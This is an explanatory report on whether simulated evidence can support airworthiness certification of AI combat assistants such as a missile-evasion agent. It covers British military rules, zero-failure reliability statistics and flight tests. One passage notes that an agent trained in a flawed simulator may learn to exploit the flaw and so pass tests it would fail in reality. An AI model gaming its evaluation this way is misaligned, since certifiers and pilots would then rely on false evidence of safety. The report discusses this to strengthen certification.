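# How far simulation can count as certification evidence for combat AI assistants

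## What does it mean to give a combat assistant credit for simulated evidence?

A combat assistant is software that advises a fighter pilot on tactics or flies manoeuvres at the pilot's command. Its decisions come from an agent, a program that has learned through practice. Nearly all of that practice happens in simulation, and so does most of the testing, because an air force cannot fire live missiles at its own crews to test software. Before the assistant enters service, it needs approval from an airworthiness authority, the body that decides whether an aircraft and its systems are safe enough to fly. The developers will have a lot of evidence from simulation and little from flight, and the authority must decide how much weight to give the simulated evidence.

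### A missile-evasion assistant

When a fighter's sensors detect an approaching missile, the pilot has a few seconds to turn, dive, release decoys or combine these. The right response depends on where the missile is, how fast it is closing and how much speed and height the aircraft can lose. A missile-evasion assistant works out which response to use. In its advisory mode, it displays a recommended manoeuvre, which the pilot flies or ignores. In its flying mode, the pilot consents with a switch, and the assistant takes the controls, carries out the manoeuvre and hands the aircraft back.

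Something close to the flying mode has already been tested in flight. In late 2025, test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California, flying an experimental F-16 derivative called the X-62A, received a warning of a simulated surface-to-air missile, and the AI on board evaded it, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). Lockheed Martin's software had direct control of the aircraft, The Aviationist (2026) reported. Even with a real jet, a real pilot and real g-forces, the test team had to simulate the threat that the manoeuvre was meant to evade.

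### What the authority decides

Britain's procedure shows what the decision involves. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) regulates every aircraft on the country's military register. Its certification process is a response to the Nimrod Review, in which Charles Haddon-Cave QC criticised confusion over whether industry or the ministry's project teams were responsible for a military aircraft's design. Under the MAA's *Manual of Military Air System Certification (MMAC)*, the applicant first selects airworthiness requirements from a specification containing hundreds of them and agrees the list with the MAA. The applicant is an official called the Type Airworthiness Authority, who does not judge the application despite the title. For each requirement, the two sides then agree a means of compliance, which is how the applicant will show that the design meets it.

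The manual lists ten codes for ways of showing compliance: a written compliance statement, design review, calculation, safety assessment, laboratory tests, ground tests, flight tests, inspection, simulation and equipment qualification. Simulation (MC8) is in the same group as flight test (MC6). The manual therefore already accepts simulation as evidence in principle, and the applicant and the authority have to agree only on whether a particular simulation can support a particular requirement. They do this early, because they must settle the certification programme before the applicant starts to demonstrate compliance. If a developer first presents simulation results after that, the results have no agreed use, however many engagements were simulated.

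An assistant will usually come to the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) as a change to a fighter that is already certified. It still needs certification, because the MAA certifies major changes to existing designs as well as new types. There may be few existing requirements that cover it. Where the specifications provide no adequate standard for a new technology, the MAA adds special conditions. Issue 3 of the manual, which the MAA replaced with Issue 4 in May 2024, has a chapter on novel technologies that covers 3D printing and multi-core processors but not learned agents. Regulators publish recommended ways of meeting their rules, but a 2026 draft of the *MAA Master Glossary* describes these as one way among others and puts the burden of proof entirely on applicants, whichever method they choose.

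### From full credit to none

Certification credit is the authority's acceptance of a piece of evidence as showing, wholly or partly, that a requirement is met. The consultancy Airworthiness Certification Services defines it for civil aviation in nearly the same terms, as acceptance that a process, product or demonstration satisfies a certification requirement. (The British manual also uses the phrase in a different sense, for relying on work that another country's regulator has already done.)

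Simulated evidence can earn different degrees of credit. The clearest scale comes from helicopter certification, where *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (Padfield, van't Hoff and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes de-risking, critical-point analysis, partial credit and full credit. These levels could apply, for example, to a requirement that the missile-evasion assistant never take the aircraft below a set height.

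- With de-risking, the test team rehearses the manoeuvres in a simulator so that the flights are safer, and the proof still comes from the flights.
- With critical-point analysis, thousands of simulated runs show which entries come closest to the floor, perhaps steep dives at high speed with a heavy load, and the team flies those.
- With partial credit, simulated results stand in for some of the flights that the authority would otherwise want.
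- With full credit, the authority accepts the simulation alone.

Padfield and his co-authors conclude that much remains to be done before simulation alone could receive full credit across all the requirements. They were writing about the flight behaviour of civil helicopters, which has been modelled for decades and involves no enemy. The case for giving a combat assistant full credit is weaker, because its simulations have less modelling work behind them and must also represent an enemy.

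A piece of evidence can earn partial credit on this scale, but the requirement it supports can't be partially met. In the British manual a requirement is either compliant or non-compliant, and the Military Aviation Authority tells applicants to avoid the term "partially compliant". If simulation earns partial credit towards the height floor, the applicant must get the rest from flight tests, analysis or a change to the design, and the requirement remains non-compliant until then.

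### How an agent learns

Developers commonly train such agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error on a very large scale. At each instant the agent receives a description of the situation, such as its own speed and height and the bearing of the missile, and chooses an action, such as a movement of the stick. It then receives a reward, a number that the developers have attached to outcomes: say plus 100 for surviving the engagement, minus 100 for a hit, and a small penalty for every second spent below the height floor. Over many engagements the training algorithm adjusts the agent's internal settings so that actions which tended to precede high totals become more likely. In mathematical terms the algorithm searches for a policy, a rule π that maps situations to actions, which makes the expected total reward

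E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

as large as possible, where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step of the engagement.

The certification problem arises because the average in that formula is taken over engagements that the simulator generates. If the simulated missile turns less tightly than the real one, training will favour a manoeuvre that escapes the simulated missile but not the real one. An inspector cannot find the error by reading the program, because no engineer wrote the policy as rules. The inspector has to observe the agent in a sample of situations, most of which can be tested only in another simulation.

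### Live, virtual and constructive

Military testers classify tests by which parts are real. Live tests put real people in real aircraft, virtual tests put real people in simulators, and constructive tests put simulated people in simulated aircraft. An agent practising against other programs is a constructive test. The AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the American defence research agency DARPA in August 2020, ended with a virtual contest in which the winning AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot flying a simulator.

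Many tests combine live and simulated parts. When AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, the aircraft was live, with a safety pilot aboard, but its adversaries and weapons were simulated, as DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes. "Flight-tested" can therefore mean several things, and an authority needs to know which parts of a test were live. In the missile-evasion flights of 2025, the airframe's response to a hard turn was live evidence, but the miss distance was not, because the missile was simulated.

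### Why simulation dominates

Simulation's first advantage over live testing is the number of trials it can run. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* (2025), an account by one of the companies whose agents flew the X-62A, describes millions of simulated dogfights a day, with the best agents advancing to stronger opponents in a league. A test force that flew a hundred live engagements every day would need more than 27 years to reach one million.

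Danger and cost are also reasons to use simulation. The rules for breaking off the live dogfights included a floor of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet from other aircraft, so the test team could not explore in the air the low and crowded situations where a mistake would matter most. The same reasons apply outside AI. Clearing a helicopter to land on a particular warship is expensive and sometimes hazardous, so *A Digital Approach To Ship-Helicopter Operations Clearance* proposes simulation as part of the evidence. In *Enabling Model-Based Aircraft Certification*, Cook, of the manufacturer Northrop Grumman, looks forward to engineering models becoming a primary source of certification data, though he also sees practical obstacles to adopting them fully. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 5812*, the British rule on simulation in airworthiness decisions, acknowledges the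 savings in time and cost but warns that every model introduces uncertainty.

The remaining reasons for using simulation are specific to combat. An air force that practises its best defensive manoeuvre in the open sky may reveal it to anyone with a radar or a satellite, whereas it can practise in secret using a simulator in a locked building. Testers also can't obtain the enemy's missiles, or the crews who fire them, on request, but they can build a threat model, which is a simulated missile or radar based on measurements or intelligence estimates.

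All this explains why developers rely on simulation, but it doesn't make a simulated result more likely to be true. An authority that accepts simulated evidence because nothing else is available should acknowledge that it is accepting a gap in the evidence.

### Training, fault-finding and proof

Developers use simulation for three purposes, often on the same computers and sometimes in the same week, and each has different requirements for the simulation.

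Training needs speed and variety more than accuracy. Developers may even deliberately vary the simulated aircraft's drag or the missile's thrust from one engagement to the next, so that the agent does not depend on one version of the physics. Simulator errors at this stage may produce a poor agent, but later tests may expose it.

Fault-finding means searching for simulated engagements in which the agent does something foolish. Even a rather crude simulator can be useful for this, because engineers can check any failure it produces. If the missile-evasion agent dives at a hillside, they can repeat the case in a better simulator, or in flight at a safe height, to see whether the fault is real. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence, since faults may occur in situations that the simulator gets wrong or that nobody tested.

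To prove a claim to an authority using simulation, an applicant has to rely on the absence of failures as evidence. The applicant must therefore know how accurate the simulator is for that particular claim, the scenarios must resemble what pilots will meet, and the software under test must be the version that will fly. It also helps greatly if the agent was not trained in the simulator used to test it. An agent that learned in training to exploit a flaw in the simulated missile will pass every test against that missile by exploiting the same flaw.

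Public accounts tend not to separate training an agent from validating it. During the missile-evasion project, called Have Remy, Lockheed's engineers corrected the code and had it back in the aircraft within hours, and The Aviationist describes the project as helping to "validate and train" the AI. Such quick corrections are an excellent way to improve an agent, but they make earlier results harder to use as proof, because those results describe a program that nobody will field. Shield AI does separate training from testing. Its agents go from digital tests to tests on aircraft hardware and then to supervised flight. But those steps decide whether an agent is ready for a test flight, which is a lower standard than fitness for squadron service. The Military Aviation Authority makes a similar distinction in the annex to its rule, where it expects simulation that supports software development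 to come under separate standards for software tools.

### Endangering the aircraft, doing the job, winning

The claim an applicant sets out to prove matters as much as the method of proving it. The most basic claim is that the assistant does not endanger the aircraft, which means it never commands a dive below the minimum height, a turn that overstresses the wings or a path that collides with a wingman. A separate claim is that it performs its specified function, for instance by offering, within half a second of a warning, a manoeuvre that defeats a listed type of missile under listed conditions. The most ambitious claim is that more crews come home and more missions succeed with the assistant than without it.

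Shield AI used separate criteria for safety and combat performance when it judged whether its agents were ready to fly, so an agent could meet one set and fail the other. The safety criteria were a minimum height and a minimum separation distance. The performance criteria were a kill rate above 90 per cent in offensive matches and a death rate below 10 per cent in defensive ones.

Airworthiness Certification Services defines airworthiness as the condition in which an item operates safely to accomplish its intended function. This covers the claims about safety and function. Whether the assistant helps to win is mainly a question for the air force that buys it, though the developers will be tempted to use the same simulations as evidence of both airworthiness and combat value.

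Safety and function are hard to separate in missile evasion. If the assistant finds no good manoeuvre and the missile hits, the missile was arguably the hazard and the assistant merely failed to remove it. If the assistant steers the pilot away from a manoeuvre that would have worked, that looks much more like endangering the aircraft. An applicant and an authority would do well to agree on which requirement covers that case before either looks at any results.

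Simulation may earn different credit for each claim, because each depends on different parts of the simulated world. Whether the aircraft breaks the height floor depends mostly on the aircraft, the terrain and the software, which the owner can measure. Whether the manoeuvre defeats the missile also depends on the threat model. Whether the assistant helps to win depends on all of these and on the choices of enemy commanders and friendly pilots, which are the hardest to check. The safety claim involves the best-known physics but is still hard to support, because "never" requires the applicant to show that a dangerous command is extremely rare.

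### Agents that fly and assistants that advise

Most of the public flight evidence comes from agents that flew the aircraft themselves. Much of it is relevant to the flying mode of a missile-evasion assistant, because it shows whether a policy trained in simulation can handle a real airframe. It is relevant to the advisory mode only for the choice of manoeuvre, because in that mode a pilot flies the aircraft.

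When the assistant advises instead of flying, the pilot adds delay. A missile closing at 1,000 metres a second covers two kilometres while the pilot spends two seconds reading the display and starting to move the stick. The best manoeuvre for an agent acting at once may be a poor one two seconds later, so a developer cannot apply survival figures from simulations in which the agent flew to a pilot following its advice. The pilot may also misread the recommendation or distrust it. But the pilot can refuse a bad recommendation, a safeguard that the flying mode has only if the pilot can take back control in time. The value of this safeguard is doubtful when the situation calls for split-second decisions, as Defence Industry Europe says the Have Remy scenario does, because the pilot may have no time to check the advice.

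Simulations without a pilot cannot show how much a pilot will trust the agent. DARPA set out to measure that trust separately, and had test pilots fly two-seat L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded their physiological responses.

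## Why can flight tests alone not show that dangerous failures are rare?

An applicant who claims that a missile-evasion assistant never dives below its height floor must show that such a dive is extremely rare. Authorities have such low rates in mind that a test force would have to fly without a failure for many years, often centuries, to demonstrate them.

### The rates that authorities set

The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1230*, the British rule on design safety targets, sets a numerical target for each failure condition, meaning a fault or combination of faults that puts the aircraft in danger. A condition that could cause a death or the loss of the aircraft must be "extremely improbable". For "Military Air Systems (Part 1)", the benchmark is at most one occurrence in 100 million flying hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). Part 1 is probably the part of Britain's military design standard that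 covers combat aircraft, although RA 1230 does not define it. The benchmark for large airliners is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Until November 2024, the British target for the whole aircraft was one loss or death per million flying hours. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Transitional Arrangements for RA 1230* (2024), this was ten times less strict than the airliner figure because military aircraft have different design priorities and society accepts more risk in military operations. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) had already pointed to a trade-off behind such differences, in which the sophisticated technology needed for protection from the enemy conflicts with the simple designs needed to guard against the aircraft's own faults.

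The US Air Force uses numerical thresholds to grade risks. Under its *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020), a hazard that could kill someone or cost $10 million is a high risk if the mishap is likely at least once in 100,000 flying hours, a serious risk if the rate is between that and one in a million, and a medium risk if it is lower still. The grade determines which officials must review the risk, and the bulletin states that it does not set design requirements. An older bulletin, *Risk Identification and Acceptance for Airworthiness Determinations* (2011), suggests that the service expected to lose 0.1 to 1 aircraft per 100,000 hours for reasons that designers control, with actual losses about ten times higher.

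The British rule sets no numerical failure target for software. The Military Aviation Authority groups software with lightning strikes and structural failure as something that "cannot be assigned a predicted failure probability", and asks developers to follow design standards whose rigour depends on how serious a failure would be. Littlewood and Strigini objected to a similar, long-standing arrangement in civil aviation. They argued that if a risk analysis shows that an aircraft needs a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, the figure must cover design faults too, and good practice alone cannot show that a program meets it. The objection is stronger for a learned agent, because the profession has much less experience of what good practice is. An applicant will therefore want to cite the test record, and the authority needs to know how much evidence a clean record provides.

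### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an agent fails each trial with unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails one time in ten will still pass ten trials in a row about 35 per cent of the time, so ten passes in a row are poor evidence that it fails less often than that.

To turn this into a limit, statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean record became implausible. The usual threshold is a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

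p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n once n reaches a few dozen. The same reasoning works for hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of t clean hours is e^(−λt), and the limit on λ is 3/t. For 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure during the tests would raise the 95 per cent figure from 3 to about 4.7.

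The limit is the highest failure rate consistent with the record, not an estimate of the true rate. After 100 trials without a failure, the limit is 3 per cent. An agent that never fails and one that fails one time in fifty could both produce that record.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the failure-free hours needed for targets down to 10⁻⁸, and its formula extends to 10⁻⁹. The last column below, added for illustration, shows how long a fleet of 100 fighters, each flying 250 hours a year, would take to collect the hours needed for 95 per cent confidence.

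| Target rate per hour | Clean hours, 95% confidence | Clean hours, 99% confidence | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 12 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 1,200 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 12,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 120,000 years |

Probability applies to software failures even though software does not wear out and a given program usually responds to the same input in the same way. Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the uncertainty lies in the world outside the program. A fault that has caused a failure once will cause it again whenever the same circumstances return, but nobody knows when they will. For the missile-evasion agent, p is the chance that the next engagement is one that it handles badly.

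### Life testing and debugging records

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made the classic case against proof by testing in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They sorted failure rates into three classes: low reliability (above 10⁻³ per hour), moderate reliability (10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ per hour), and ultrareliability (below 10⁻⁷ per hour). The British benchmark of 10⁻⁸ falls in the ultrareliable class.

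They then calculated how long a tester would wait to see one failure in a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails, and testing n copies at once divides the expected wait for the first failure by n. The wait would be more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and they thought that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. A trustworthy estimate needs more than one failure, so a proper test would take even longer.

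Developers also have a record of the faults they have found and fixed. From this record, reliability-growth models predict the latest version's failure rate by extending the trend across earlier versions. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, the level that a control program running ten times a second would need. The line reached that level after 23 corrections. But testers can correct a fault only after it causes a failure, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the line stays straight.

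The faults that testers find first are the ones that appear often. Littlewood and Strigini followed the debugging of a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Over that period, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

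Using several programs instead of one does not solve the problem either. An aircraft that follows the majority of three versions, each written by a separate team, would have a tiny failure rate if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected from independent versions. Agents trained in the same simulator could share even more failures, since they would all have learned from its errors.

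Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing from a different direction. They imagined an assessor with no prior opinion of a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so it has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of 10,000 more is only 9 per cent. An assessor who wanted an even chance of a billion clean hours would have to watch a billion clean hours first.

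### What a few dozen flights can support

Three flight campaigns described in a later section ran to 21 flights, 27 intercepts and 100 test points (planned manoeuvres or conditions). If, hypothetically, none of them had produced a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limits on the failure rate would be about 13 per cent per flight, 10.5 per cent per intercept and 3 per cent per test point. If the 21 flights had lasted an hour and a half each, the limit would be about 0.1 failures per flying hour, roughly ten million times the British benchmark.

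Test campaigns of this size can provide some evidence about performance. Shield AI's readiness criteria, for example, included a death rate below 10 per cent in defensive matches. Twenty-nine engagements without a death would support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, so 27 would be slightly too few and 100 would be more than enough. But these campaigns provide almost no evidence about a catastrophic fault that appears once in 10,000 flights, because a campaign of 21 flights would miss it 99.8 per cent of the time.

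Even these modest limits hold only if the trials are independent, which is hard to achieve in a flight-test programme. A test team that flies the same entry ten times, at the same height and speed against the same simulated missile, learns little more than it did from the first run, so counting ten trials would overstate the evidence.

The trials must also represent how pilots will use the assistant. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in testing be identical to the mix in service, and they show why a close match is not enough. Some software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the old record but occasionally occurs in the new use, the software will occasionally fail, however long the old record was. They also describe a program whose developers were sure that it did not depend on satellite navigation.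 The program soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a jammer. A fighter will routinely encounter jamming. It may also have to fight at 500 feet, which trials flown above a 10,000-foot floor do not represent.

The team must also detect every failure. If the simulated missile is easier to escape than the real one, they will record some failures as successes.

### Changing the software restarts the count

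Developers are most likely to break the condition that the software stay the same. The bound applies to one program with one failure probability. If engineers correct the code after a flight, the next flight tests a different program.

The conservative course, which Littlewood recommends, is to treat the program as new after each fix and count only the failure-free running since then. A fix usually improves the program, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad one can do. Test results from before the fix describe only the old version, so they contain no information about any fault the fix introduced.

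If a team flies 21 clean flights but changes the agent after the seventh and the fourteenth, only the last seven count for the final version, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 13 to 35 per cent. If the team changes the agent after every flight, the final version has one flight at most, and one clean flight leaves a limit of 95 per cent. With corrections as quick as those in the Have Remy project, very few flights would count towards this kind of proof.

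An engineer who changes a few lines of conventional code can often show which functions the change affects. Retraining an agent may be a bigger change, because it adjusts many internal settings at once and may alter the agent's responses in situations unrelated to the problem it was meant to fix. An applicant who wants credit for flights made before retraining therefore needs to argue that the agent's behaviour in the relevant situations has stayed the same.

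### When counting does work

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory disputes the view that software reliability cannot be measured, though not as official policy. He begins with what happens when engineers refuse to give a number. Suppose a program and a mechanical device back each other up, and a separate part fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵. Engineers who cannot quantify the program's reliability often enter an absurdly small failure probability for it, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the separate part look like the weak point. But if the program and the device each have a realistic failure probability of 10⁻², they fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the pair is the weak point. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would have directed effort there.

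Ashmore also shows that some software can be tested enough times. If about 4.6 million tests produce no failures, they support a failure probability of no more than one in a million with 99 per cent confidence, and a computer can run that many. For very small programs, a tester can even try every possible input. Three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags, for example, have about 134 million possible combinations, which his test system could cover within a day on 32 processor cores.

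Even if the missile-evasion agent took just ten 16-bit measurements, it would have more than 10⁴⁸ possible inputs, too many to test exhaustively, and it also responds to how a situation develops over time. Exhaustive testing would help more with a small program that checks the agent's commands. Ashmore concedes that for real-time software, where the target is a failure rate per hour, the 4.6 million tests become 4.6 million hours, which stretches "the bounds of plausibility". His method also needs an automatic way to recognise a wrong answer, which is easy for a minimum height but hard for a choice between two plausible turns. His argument therefore holds for components of an assistant, but it does not support relying on flight tests alone, because the millions of tests run on computers.

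### Credit for what the assessor already knows

The zero-failure bound does not account for evidence from before the first trial, such as design reviews, laboratory tests and the record of earlier versions. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can include this evidence by stating an initial belief as a set of probabilities, then revising it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this approach but show that it requires strong initial beliefs. An assessor can conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure only if they believed roughly that before the test began.

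There is an obvious temptation to choose a convenient starting belief. Conservative Bayesian methods reduce it by asking for a limited statement and assuming the worst about the rest. Ladkin and Littlewood mention one version, which combines a record of use with evidence that the software contains no faults. A simple form of the calculation shows how it works. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the agent has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, let q be the probability that it fails on any trial. After n clean trials, the probability that the next one fails is

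(1 − θ) q (1 − q)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The method uses the value of q that gives the highest probability of failure on the next trial, so the assessor does not have to guess it. A large q makes a clean record unlikely and a very small q adds little risk, so the worst value lies in between, a little above 1/n. The probability of failure on the next trial is then at most about 0.28/n if θ is 50 per cent, and about 0.04/n if θ is 90 per cent.

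For 100 clean test points, that means 0.28 per cent or 0.04 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for an assessor who starts with no prior knowledge. This helps, but reaching 10⁻⁸ per trial would still take about four million clean trials at 90 per cent confidence.

The argument then depends on how θ is estimated. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and the assessor began with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes would give 92 per cent, but no developer of combat agents yet has ten fielded products with long safety records. Littlewood notes that perfection is also hard to believe of anything complex, and suggests claiming it for a simple backup instead. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 per cent chance that the backup is imperfect, the two together fail no more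 than once in a million demands, provided that the doubts about each are independent. For a combat assistant, the natural candidate for the backup is a run-time monitor, a separate program that overrides the agent at set limits.

### Functions that need only moderate rates

Many of an assistant's functions do not need a failure rate anywhere near 10⁻⁸. If the assistant recommends the second-best turn, the pilot loses some advantage but usually survives. Even where lives depend on a function, the right comparison may be with a pilot flying without the assistant. Littlewood and Strigini argue, using robotic surgery as their example, that a moderately dependable machine can still lower the risk of a task at which people often fail. The same reasoning applies to a pilot who has a few seconds to escape a missile.

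Pilots also need missile evasion only rarely, so it makes sense to measure its failures per demand. Showing that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. If pilots in a war met one missile every 100 flying hours, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would add at most one loss per 100,000 hours. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station provides a precedent for accepting such a target. Its protection software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. As Littlewood recounts, the experts concluded that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, and a reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that this was enough.

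An authority might not readily accept the per-demand figure. For emergency life-saving systems such as ejection seats, the US Air Force calculates the risk both per use and per flying hour and uses whichever is greater. If it put a missile-evasion assistant in that category, a fatal failure once in 1,000 uses would count as a high risk. The flying mode also creates a risk that the assistant will take the controls when nobody has asked it to. That could happen in any hour of any flight, with or without a missile threat, so the hourly targets apply to it in full.

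Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can check quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would reach even their most demanding target. But each demand on the missile-evasion assistant takes minutes to set up and fly. At four engagements a flight, the 3,000 failure-free demands would take 750 flights with unchanged software, so a developer who wants them sooner has to collect most of them in simulation.

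## What do military and civil rules require before a simulation counts?

A developer who has collected 3,000 missile engagements in simulation still has to convince an authority that the simulator is trustworthy. The rules mostly govern how the simulator's developers build and check it, how much a decision may depend on it, and who has to agree to its use. They rarely specify how accurate it must be.

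### The British rule

Britain's rule on simulation, the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article (RA) 5812* (2021), is now at Issue 3, dated 30 May 2025. According to the authority's *Notice of Authorized Amendment*, the only change from Issue 2 is a new footnote referring readers to the defence ministry's general policy on modelling and simulation. The authority's *Type Airworthiness Engineering (TAE) 5000 Series Regulatory Articles* (2026), a collection updated in May 2026, also includes Issue 3.

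Only two sentences of RA 5812 are binding. The applicant must ensure that any simulation used to support an airworthiness decision is developed and assured in a way that suits its intended use, where assurance means the work that justifies confidence in the simulation. If the applicant wants certification credit for the simulation, they must also demonstrate that suitability to the MAA and present the evidence at set points in the certification process. The rest of the article is recommended methods and guidance.

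According to an annex, the purpose of the grading that follows is that a simulation should provide as much confidence as the activity it replaces. A simulation that replaces 100 flight test points need only provide the confidence that flying them would have given. Flying 100 points without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 3 per cent, so an applicant could meet the standard and still be unable to show that dangerous failures are rare.

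### Influence and consequence

The Military Aviation Authority asks applicants to grade each simulation by its criticality, which is high when a misleading result could do great harm. Criticality combines the simulation's level of influence on a decision with the consequence of getting that decision wrong. The level of influence depends on how much other evidence exists, how good it is and how the applicant intends to use it. The MAA calls criticality the product of influence and consequence, but both are categories, so applicants read the result from a table:

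| Consequence of a wrong decision | Controlling influence | Significant | Moderate | Minor | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A | B | B | C |
| Critical | A | B | B | C | C |
| Major | B | B | C | C | D |
| Minor | B | C | C | D | D |

The applicant first chooses a recognised standard for building and checking simulations. The level then determines how much of that standard applies:

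- At Level A, the applicant must meet every requirement in the standard and also argue that the risks from the more serious consequences have been dealt with.
- At Level B, the applicant must meet every requirement.
- At Level C, the applicant may adapt the requirements, but needs the MAA's agreement if the simulation is to earn certification credit.
- At Level D, the applicant decides which requirements to apply and does not need the MAA's agreement.

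The MAA adapted this table from a NASA standard. NASA's highest category covers any death or permanent disability, whereas Britain's hazard matrix rates one or two deaths as critical, and three or more, or a single death among the public, as catastrophic. To allow for this, the MAA shifted the levels towards the less severe consequences and added Level A at the top.

The MAA leaves the applicant to propose the extra work for Level A, and offers examples such as a fixed limit on acceptable uncertainty. Suppose the simulated missile passes 40 metres from the aircraft and its warhead is lethal within 15 metres. That 25-metre margin is enough if the simulation is accurate to within 10 metres, but not if it could be wrong by 50. A limit agreed in advance would stop the applicant from deciding after the runs how much error to tolerate.

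The whole table is a worked example, and an applicant may propose another method.

### Where the missile-evasion assistant falls

Suppose the applicant wants to show that the assistant never dives below its height floor. If a single-seat fighter dives into the sea, one person dies, and the consequence is critical. If it dives into a village, the consequence is catastrophic. Crews will fly over land, so the applicant should assume the catastrophic case.

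If simulation is the controlling evidence, it falls in Level A in both the catastrophic and critical cases. If flight evidence reduces its influence to significant, the critical case drops to Level B but the catastrophic case stays at Level A. Once the influence is moderate, both cases are at Level B, and the applicant no longer needs the additional safety argument but must still meet the full standard. The catastrophic case would reach Level C only if the simulation's influence were negligible, which would leave little reason to claim credit for it.

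The MAA does not say how many flights make a simulation's influence moderate, and the answer should depend on the claim. A hundred well-chosen test points could provide most of the evidence about how the aircraft pulls out of a steep dive, with the simulation filling in the conditions between them. The same hundred points would provide almost no evidence about a faulty command that appears once in 10,000 engagements, so the simulation would remain the controlling evidence for that claim. The applicant and the MAA should grade each claim separately, even when all the results come from one simulator.

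The grading also affects developers who want to reuse a training simulator. The MAA recognises that an applicant may build a simulation that has little influence on decisions and later want to rely on it more. It advises against this because the missing assurance is hard to reconstruct afterwards, although old records may help. A team that might use its training simulator as evidence should therefore plan for the higher level from the start.

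### What an acceptable standard contains

Few standards cover particular uses of simulation, and the MAA warns that they do not all give the same confidence. It therefore lists ten components it expects a suitable standard to contain. If no single standard has them all, the applicant can combine several with company processes and past assurance records. The right-hand column below illustrates what each component could mean for the missile-evasion simulation.

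| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Verification, validation and pedigree of data and inputs | Where the missile's turn rate came from and who checked it |
| A mechanism for measuring compliance | A set of criteria that an auditor can score |
| Verification and validation of the particular simulation | Checks on the code, and comparisons with flight data |
| Characterisation of uncertainty | A range for the miss distance instead of a single figure |
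| Sensitivity analysis | The fall in survival if the missile turns 10 per cent more tightly |
| Competence | Evidence that the people running the simulation understand its limits |
| Methods for analysing and interpreting results | A definition of "escape" written before the runs |
| Change management | A record of which simulator and agent versions produced each result |
| Processes for reporting results | Reports that include failures and discarded runs |
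| Good practice in user-interface design | A display that makes it hard to load the wrong missile |

These components apply to simulations that are not "software related". For those that are, the MAA refers applicants to DO-330, a civil standard for qualifying software tools. Qualification shows that a tool meets its specification, so a simulator could qualify and still model the missile badly.

A simulator that tests a learned agent seems to belong in both groups, because it checks software and also represents an aircraft, an atmosphere and a missile. RA 5812 does not settle which route the applicant should take. The cautious choice is to take both, using DO-330 for the parts that run and score the tests and the ten components for the parts that model the physics and the threat. DO-330 may still not be enough. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled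 Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Dmitriev and others, who recommended adjusting the standard to cover data management and model training.

### How an applicant claims the credit

British military certification has six phases: obtaining approvals for the organisations involved, agreeing the requirements, agreeing the certification programme, demonstrating compliance, review by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), and work after certification. The MAA expects an applicant who wants credit for simulation to do the following during these phases.

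1. In the certification strategy, describe the general approach to developing and assuring simulations.
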